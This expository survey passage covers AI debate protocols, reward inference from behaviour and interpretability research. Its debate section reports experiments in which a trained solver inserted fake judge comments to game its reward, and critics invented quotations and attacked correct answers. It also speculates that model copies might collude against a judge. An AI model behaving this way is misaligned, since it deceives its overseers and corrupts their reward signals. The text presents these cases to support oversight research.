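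Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the false claim. One debater, the prover, still divides the argument into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true, and the prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, so that it expects one to be false. A prover who does not know where the factor is cannot show that any of these probabilities is far off.

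Honest provers can lose too. If the number really were prime, the estimator could express the same tiny doubts about each range, and together they would again be enough to reject the argument. The prover would have to find another argument whose conclusion did not depend on such small changes in probability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. If the prover cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. The 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

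Their guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions and requires the estimator to adapt to the prover it faces. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. In its example, an AI system defends a claim by stating that two-thirds of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it, though a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so the system has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the supposedly supporting two-thirds has at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of choosing one the system misdescribed.

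If the system instead claims the support of 50 out of 99 papers, a single false one could overturn the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the opponent object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the system then loses.

If the parts are arguments that the debaters can divide further, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ measures sensitivity and d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1/64 per debate, so 300 debates would catch a lie at least about 99% of the time. If each claim has 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. Honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, as it is for bidders in a second-price auction. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about human judgement.

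### Judges who make mistakes

These proofs assume that the judge answers sufficiently simple questions correctly, but real judges are less reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half started with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single AI system argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not improve.

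The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. Style can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added rhetorical tricks such as jargon to one side of debates about detective stories, and the verdicts of 369 people moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater may have used accurate evidence to steer how the judge interprets it.

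Debate seems to help most when the critic can give the judge useful information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique produced no measurable improvement.

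### Debaters found by search

An equilibrium result describes what happens if the agents have the aims the designer assumes and play well. Bidders for spectrum mostly want profit and can hire game theorists. The clearinghouse for doctors could tell students that honest ranking was their best strategy. But AI developers find their debaters by search, so they cannot be sure that the debaters will learn either the intended aim or the best strategy.

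There is some evidence that this kind of training can work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately after the debaters were trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge did not have this effect.

In the most informative test so far, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using only the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. Without an opponent, the solver learned to cheat by inserting comments into its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then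 trained the solver alongside a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With the critic, the solver did not develop the same tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't have the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

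The critic did not become honest, however. In early trials it won nearly every debate by writing long arguments that impressed the judge, until the researchers limited the number of words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They also told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics learned to attack those too, because doing so earned them reward. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations. When the researchers rewarded a critic specifically for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned only slowly.

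Prover-estimator debate has done worse in practice so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to play it on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and the prover's strategy barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the models can learn through training. Their experiment is weak evidence about the protocol, since the models may have been too small to divide an argument sensibly and the verdicts they learned from were noisy. It does show that training won't necessarily find a good equilibrium that exists in theory.

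The debates designed by Li and colleagues have dominant strategies, which should make training easier because a debater's best strategy no longer depends on its opponent's. But honesty is dominant only if the judge answers the final questions correctly. If exaggeration impresses the judge, it may be the best strategy in the game the developers have actually built. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, not only on which answers a debate could certify.

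The debaters' aims are even harder to know. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the instruction. They describe this as a relatively mild test, since an aim a model acquired through training might be harder to remove. A model with such an aim could also play well during training for its own reasons. Two copies of it might then cooperate against the judge, as the two bidders for the painting could against the seller. A proof that neither copy gains by lying alone would not rule this out.

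Other incentive schemes depend on similar assumptions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes the person a player instead of a judge, and studies when they should check an AI agent's actions. It proves that less checking can still be safe, but only if the game's structure meets certain conditions.

Debate researchers are now doing the kind of experimental work that Roth thought market design needed, and a word limit on critics is a patch much like the FCC's limit on bids. But the FCC could see when bidders were exploiting its rules. Kenton and colleagues could see the cheating in their experiment because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. Developers would not have correct answers for the tasks where they most need debate.

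## Inferring hidden causes and hidden goals

A mechanism designer can sometimes give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. A radiologist looking for a tumour cannot ask anyone where it is, and a developer who asks a trained model about its aims cannot rely on the answer. Both have to infer a cause from its effects, which is an identification problem. Mathematicians first studied such problems for physical causes, where it is clearer what makes them solvable.

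### Well-posed and ill-posed problems

The mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions for a well-posed problem, which Burger gives as follows:

- Existence: the problem has a solution for all suitable data.
- Uniqueness: it has only one solution.
- Stability: the solution depends continuously on the data, so a small enough error in the data causes only a small error in the solution.

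A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Identification problems usually have a solution, and the unknown is identifiable if that solution is unique. Stability is the condition they fail most often, according to Kaltenbacher (2005), in *Parameter Identification in Partial Differential Equations*. Mathematicians at first thought that ill-posed problems made no practical sense, but such problems turned out to be common throughout science and engineering, according to the University of Waterloo laboratory.

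Two equations are enough to show the difficulty:

x + y = 2
x + 1.001y = 2.001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. Suppose the last number is a measurement and the instrument reads 2.002 instead. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.001y = 0.002, so y = 2 and x = 0. An error of 0.05% in one reading has changed the answer completely, although both systems have a unique solution. The two equations are so alike that the difference between x and y hardly affects the data.

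There is a limit to how much the equations can magnify an error when there are two unknowns, but there may be no limit when the unknown is a whole curve. Burger's example is finding the slope of a measured curve. Suppose the measurements include a ripple with a typical size of 0.001 that repeats 1,000 times across the interval. The ripple is almost invisible in the curve, but it changes the slope by about 6, and a ripple of the same size that repeated more often would change it even more.

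### Regularisation

The usual remedy is to add information that the data do not contain. In Tikhonov regularisation, the analyst chooses the x that minimises

‖Ax − b‖² + α‖x − x₀‖².

Here b is the data, A is the forward model, which predicts the data from a candidate cause x, and x₀ is a guess made in advance. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data and the second penalises distance from the guess. The number α sets the balance between them. For the two equations, with a guess of zero for both unknowns, the results are:

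| α | Answer if the reading is 2.001 | Answer if the reading is 2.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 0.001 | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 4 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

With α = 0.001, the measurement error no longer matters. With α = 4, the answer is stable but wrong, because the two numbers should add up to 2.

The penalty amounts to a prior belief about x. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the analyst's belief about x follows a bell curve centred on x₀ with variance τ², then the most probable x minimises the formula with α = σ²/τ². A more confident belief has a smaller τ² and therefore a larger α. The Waterloo laboratory warns that giving the prior too little weight leaves the answer ambiguous, and giving it too much makes the answer match the analyst's expectations. It calls the second problem "the Law of Self-Fulfilling Prophecies."

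Even with a well-chosen α, the method relies on the prior being right. If the true values had been 0 and 2, the correct reading would have been 2.002, and the method with α = 0.001 would still have returned (1.00, 1.00). That answer misses the reading by only 0.001, so the mistake would be hard to detect from the fit. Regularisation also reduces accuracy. For the slope of a smooth curve, Burger's bound on the error shrinks only with the square root of the error in the data, so making the bound ten times smaller requires data a hundred times more accurate.

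### Tomography and seismic imaging

Computed tomography (CT) is a successful example of identification. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body along many lines and measures how much gets through, which gives the total absorption along each line. The absorption at each point must then be calculated from these totals. Suppose a picture has four squares, each either 0 or 1, and every row and column adds up to 1. The two 1s must lie on a diagonal, but the totals are the same for both diagonals. One more measurement, along a diagonal, distinguishes them. Johann Radon proved in 1917 that the totals along all possible lines determine the whole picture. Godfrey Hounsfield's first clinical scanner, first used on a patient in 1971, took 28,800 readings to calculate the absorption at 6,400 points.

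CT works well because physicists know accurately how tissue absorbs X-rays, the scanner can take measurements from every side, and the range of plausible images is narrow. Absorption is never negative, it is nearly zero outside the body, and the software can treat the finest detail as noise.

A restrictive prior can replace some measurements. In impedance tomography, engineers apply voltages to the surface of an object and measure the currents to infer how well each part inside conducts. Burger explains that this normally takes measurements for a large class of voltage patterns. If the object contains only two materials with known conductivities, a single pattern can be enough to distinguish the shape of the inner material from similar shapes.

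Seismic imaging is harder. Geophysicists send vibrations into the ground and record the echoes at the surface. An echo that returns to the source after 2 seconds may come from a layer 2 km down, if the waves travel at 2 km per second, or from one 3 km down, if they travel at 3 km per second. Geophysicists can tell these cases apart by placing a recorder 3 km from the source, where the echo arrives after 2.5 seconds in the first case and about 2.24 seconds in the second.

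In real ground, the waves' speed varies from place to place and the waves bend, so their paths depend on what the geophysicists want to find. The geophysicists can also usually measure from only one side. They start with a guess about the ground, simulate the echoes and adjust the guess, but a poor first guess can lead to a wrong picture that small adjustments do not improve. Drilling a well provides an independent check.

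To infer a person's goals, an analyst needs a forward model of how goals lead to behaviour, and nobody has one as accurate as the physics of X-rays.

### From a control law to an objective

The mathematical study of this problem began in optimal control, where an engineer chooses an objective and calculates the best control law for it. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question: for which objectives is a given control law optimal?

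Take the unstable plant from the section on controllers, dx/dt = x + u, where x is the drift and u is the controller's push. Suppose the objective is to minimise the total over time of q·x² + u², where q is the penalty on drift relative to effort. The optimal law is then

u = −(1 + √(1 + q))·x.

An observer who sees the law u = −3x can conclude that q = 3. Multiplying the objective by ten would not change the behaviour, so the observer can identify only the relative penalty. The law u = −1.5x also makes the drift die away, but it is not optimal for any such objective, because the optimal gain (the size of the number that multiplies x) is always at least 2. The optimal gain is therefore at least twice the gain needed for stability, which is why the optimal controllers in that section tolerated a motor that lost up to half its strength.

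In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward function, which gives a number for each step an agent takes. Developers look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal.

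Ng and Russell require the observed action in every state to lead to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every action then leads to a total of zero and every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. To avoid such answers, they looked for a reward that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) show that they also limited the size of the reward and penalised rewards spread over many states. These preferences are again a form of regularisation, and they come from the analyst.

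Ramachandran and Amir instead combined a prior with the observed actions to calculate a probability for each possible reward, so the analyst did not have to choose one.

### Noisy choices

Because people do not always choose the best action, many methods assume that they choose better actions more often. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its value. If someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, tea is worth about 1 unit more to them. If they choose it 95% of the time, it is worth about 3 units more. If they always choose tea, we can infer that they prefer it, but not by how much.

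*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar contrast for an agent that is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can generally infer no more from the agent's behaviour than its preferred action in each state. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the observer can estimate the reward itself, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state.

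Economists had long used almost the same model to infer what workers and shoppers want. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that standard versions of the economists' model and of inverse reinforcement learning predict exactly the same behaviour. The economists' model attributes inconsistent choices to changes in taste that the observer cannot see, while the machine-learning model attributes them to a bonus the agent gets for varying its choices. Because the predictions are identical, no record of choices can show which explanation is right.

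### Goals and irrationality

A chess player who loses every game might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make a general argument from this ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

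For any reward and any policy, some planner turns one into the other. Three pairs that always fit are:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to do exactly what π prescribes, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what π prescribes, and always chooses the worst action by their own standards.

Further observation does not help, since the pairs predict the same behavior in every situation. An AI system that knew the person's whole policy but assumed nothing about the planner could not rule out any reward. Whatever the system did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

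Scientists usually choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short addition that applies the planner to the reward makes any such program produce the policy, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the policy alone. The three pairs above need little more than a description of the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible.

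They then argued that a sensible account of the person would be longer, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to quantify each of these effects. Armstrong and Mindermann described this part of the argument as mostly qualitative.

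A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the argument shows only that the sensible account is complicated. The shortest program that produces human behaviour may be complicated too, and may work by representing what people want and how they go wrong. The critic added that a similar argument would count against physics, because someone could replace laws and initial conditions with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. A follow-up post to the paper, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, observes that if two physical theories make identical predictions, people can use either one. But two accounts of a person's goals can make identical predictions about the person and still imply opposite advice for anyone trying to help.

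The critic is right that the paper does not prove that the sensible account is longer than necessary. But simplicity still cannot distinguish that account from one in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program. An AI system that accepted the reversed account would work against the person at every step.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about one another's motives. Even the weak assumption that people act closer to the best way of getting what they want than to the worst rules out the explanation that they want the opposite of what they seem to want and are as bad as possible at getting it.

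*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such assumptions are enough in practice. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who does not know that people underestimate how long work takes might conclude that the student likes losing sleep. The researchers simulated agents with various biases that moved around a grid to collect rewards, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. They assumed that an agent planned in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knew the agent's goals in some of the tasks or that the agent was close to optimal.

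Learning the biases sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the results far more than learning the biases improved them. Better networks might reduce this effect, though the method would still depend on the assumptions.

### Which rewards the data can distinguish

Even when the observer has the right planner, some rewards remain indistinguishable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards these are for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each.

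| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann choices in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average |
| Boltzmann comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Changes to the reward for steps that can never happen |

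Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Here γ is the discount rate, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole plan, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). All plans from the same starting state therefore change by the same amount, and their order stays the same.

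Noiseless comparisons reveal less than the noisy ones in the table, because they show which behaviour is better but not by how much. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people making mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the potential-shaping result to continuous states and actions, for a fixed starting distribution and environment. In that setting, behaviour also does not determine the reward for situations the agent practically never reaches.

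An analyst can always choose one reward from those that fit an agent's behaviour, for instance by fixing the reward of one action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how to calculate such a reward with standard prediction methods. However, the underlying model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, so the method returns a reward even when the model is wrong, and that reward may not be the agent's own.

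### Small errors in the model of behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be if the model of behaviour is only slightly wrong. They measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the rewards are almost unrelated. For the standard models, they proved that any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a difference of about 0.5. Errors in the assumed effects of actions can do the same.

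Potential shaping explains why. Suppose a person's discount rate is 0.95 and the analyst uses 0.96. The analyst cannot use behaviour to distinguish the person's reward from one with 0.95·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) added. At a discount rate of 0.96, the harmless shaping term would be 0.96·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the addition leaves an extra −0.01·Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, this is a penalty of 10 for entering that state, which may outweigh everything the person cares about. A smaller error in the discount rate can produce the same penalty if Φ is larger.

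These results concern the worst case, and a prior against very large rewards would exclude many of the bad examples. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. The proofs therefore show that an approximately correct model does not guarantee small errors, but they do not show how large the errors usually are.

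### Acting well without knowing the whole reward

A designer may not need to know the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether the data contain enough information. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be what the designer wants to calculate from R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. For example, a designer who only wants the best policy in the same environment doesn't need to distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

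In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng used this freedom to copy an expert. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be speed, time in each lane and number of collisions. If a machine matches the expert's average on every feature, it earns the same reward as the expert whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's reward, even though it might never recover that reward.

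This freedom can disappear when the environment changes. Suppose a robot's path across a kitchen is equally likely to be wet or dry. A reward of 5 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 10 for dry and 0 for wet, so both rewards produce the same Boltzmann choices in that kitchen. In another kitchen, where the path is wet 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 5 but the second averages only 1. If another route is worth 3, the original path is better under the first reward and the other route is better under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the probabilities differ, rewards that were indistinguishable in the old environment can have any average in the new one.

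Even a modest form of reward inference can be impossible when other people are involved. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers the problem of finding a reward that leads to nearly the same strategic behaviour as a player's exact reward, without having to recover the exact reward. It finds that observing a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to find such a reward.

An assistance game lets the machine keep learning while it acts. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea under another name, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function, updates these probabilities as it watches the person, and chooses actions that are good on average under the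 current probabilities.

For example, suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that someone wants tea and a 40% chance that they want coffee. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −10, and asking a question subtracts 1. Making tea without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The robot should therefore ask unless it is more than 95% sure which drink the person wants. It doesn't need to know how much the person likes tea compared with anything else.

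The robot still needs a model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the meaning of an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals. For example, filling a kettle is good evidence of wanting tea only if the person would have made coffee without one. A person who understands this can choose actions that make their goal clear.

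Researchers have made progress on the calculations. Most earlier experiments had about ten possible rewards or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10^400 possible rewards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. It compares the reward they earn with a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned, so the assistant can score well without identifying the person's preferences exactly.

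*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. The objection matters less for making drinks, where a simple score describes what the person wants well enough, than for choices where people change their minds or hold conflicting values. An incomplete list of options can also mislead the robot. If it considers only tea and coffee but the person wants water, then once the person turns down coffee, the robot becomes certain that they want tea and stops asking.

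## Reverse engineering brains, chips and neural networks

A system's behaviour often fits several explanations, but examining its internal parts may rule some of them out. A brain, a computer chip or a neural network has too many parts for anyone to see at a glance how they work together. Researchers therefore record, damage or stimulate the parts and reason from the effects.

### Gregory's radio

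Neurologists have long used injuries to infer what parts of the brain do, concluding, for example, that an area produces speech if people lose their speech after damage to it. The psychologist Richard Gregory questioned this reasoning in his 1961 essay *The Brain as an Engineering Problem*. Removing any of several resistors from a radio may make it howl, but it doesn't follow that the resistors are there to prevent howling. Gregory noted that neurophysiologists who saw comparable effects had proposed "suppressor regions" in the brain.

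For example, a resistor might set how strongly one stage of the radio amplifies the signal. Without it, the stage may amplify so much that a little sound leaking back to its input builds up into a howl. The howl comes from the parts that remain, so someone who doesn't already know roughly how a radio works can learn little from it about the missing part.

The same mistake can occur in reverse. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* describes how some researchers learned that damage to Broca's area causes difficulty producing speech, then assumed that anyone with this difficulty had damage there. When a function depends on several areas, the symptom shows only that at least one of them is damaged.

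Evidence from damage can still be useful. Before removing a tumour, a surgeon can stimulate a site in the brain to disable it temporarily. If the patient develops a symptom, the surgeon may avoid cutting there, without needing a theory of what the site computes.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

Nobody knows how the brain works in enough detail to check whether neuroscientists' methods find the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried those methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This chip powered the Apple I, and a nearly identical one powered an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation of it to run games.

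An engineer would explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would recover anything like this description.

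They used three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In the equivalent of a brain lesion, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the game's first frame. Damaging any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Damaging any of the rest made no difference.

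None of those 186 transistors is specific to a game, though the usual reasoning would label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The games are programs stored outside the chip, and the transistors carry out general operations, such as part of an addition. If only Donkey Kong happened to subtract while starting up, damage to the subtraction circuit would stop that game alone, even though any payroll program would need the circuit too. With a different set of games, the list of "Donkey Kong transistors" would change.

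The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

- Some transistors switched most often when the last pixel drawn had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond most to a particular stimulus. The five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- Average activity in different regions had rhythms like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.
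- A statistical test of which regions influence one another found some real connections and missed others.
- A method that reduced all the activity to six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise these because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare them with.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" started with a chip's complete wiring and the ability to record every transistor, so more data would not have helped. The paper suggests that better theories and cleaner experiments might have. A researcher who knew that processors contain adders could look for one, and the effects of damage would be easier to interpret if the chip were repeating a single operation instead of starting a whole game.

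### Whether a chip can stand in for a brain

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and evolved to be highly specialised. A chip can run any program, while in the brain "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections.

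Randomness and spare circuits should make a brain harder to analyse than a chip, so they are not a good defence of the methods. The objection about software is stronger. The lesion results were misleading partly because the games were stored outside the chip. An animal stores what it has learned in its brain, so some neurons might be specific to one skill. Like a brain, a trained neural network stores what it has learned within itself, in its weights, but researchers can read every part of it and repeat every run, as they can with the simulated chip.

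In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that Jonas and Kording did not try direct stimulation. He describes a study in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues examined young zebrafish, which swim to hold their place when a moving pattern makes them feel they are drifting. The researchers recorded nearly all of each fish's neurons and used a laser to destroy small groups that were active during swimming. The effects varied, and the fish swam more often after losing one area thought to be important for swimming. The researchers then stimulated small groups of neurons to see which others responded.

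Benster argues that this approach could work on a chip. A researcher could learn what a transistor does by controlling its inputs and measuring its output, then do the same for a logic gate, an adder and so on. But nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or even whether it has a hierarchy of modules.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that someone who has reverse-engineered a circuit should be able to find the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some desired way. It proves that no algorithm can pass this demanding test for every circuit, but gives toy examples where it can be passed. As in Christiano and Wentworth's dispute about programs that halt, the lack of a method that works for every possible system doesn't rule out success with a particular one.

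### Features, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by its internal computations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

The obvious parts of a neural network are its neurons, each of which produces a number, called its activation, for a given input. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A network often represents a feature as a pattern of activation across many neurons. It can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few features are active at once.

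Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Favouring a few patterns is a form of regularisation. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

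A circuit is a part of a neural network, including its connections, that carries out some task. In a network that recognises rectangles, for example, some neurons might detect edges, others might combine edges into right angles, and a last group might detect when there are four right angles.

Researchers test a hypothesis about what a circuit does by intervening in the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists several kinds of ablation: replacing a part's activations with zeros, with their average over many inputs, or with their values on a different input, and adding random noise to them.

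In activation patching, researchers replace some of a model's activations on one input with its activations on another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the second prompt but replaces one part's activations with those from the first. If the answer changes to "Paris", that part carried information about the landmark or its city. Researchers can also strengthen a feature, which is called steering. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

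*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers are repeating the mistake that the chip study exposed, by mapping correlations in systems whose design nobody has specified. This criticism is reasonable for methods that only record activity, but less fair to patching, in which the researcher chooses exactly how the two runs differ, much like the cleaner experiments that Jonas and Kording wanted. Ablations still face Gregory's problem, since they show what the rest of the network does without the missing part.

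### A small network explained in full

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most complete successes, the reverse engineering of a small network that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 0 comes after 112.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it calculates the sine and cosine of w·a and w·b, where w = 2πk/113. It then combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

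cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single frequency is not enough to identify the right answer. With k = 41, an answer that is wrong by 11 still scores 0.998, because 11 × 41 = 451 is almost exactly four times 113. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.83. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

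The researchers could see the waves in the network's weights and activations. Ablating any of the five frequencies made the answers worse, while ablating any other frequency did not. Their account therefore explains why the network is right on pairs of numbers that were not in its training data, which a list of test results could not explain.

They also had the advantage of studying modular addition, which mathematicians understand, so once they noticed repeating waves they could guess what the waves were for. This is like knowing in advance that a chip contains adders. An explanation of one network also may not apply to the next. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to the network's design could lead it to learn a different method for the same task.

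### Tracing a commercial model

Language models do many things for which no such theory exists. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was then selling. They built an approximate copy in which features replaced many neurons, then traced which features affected which others as the model answered a particular prompt.

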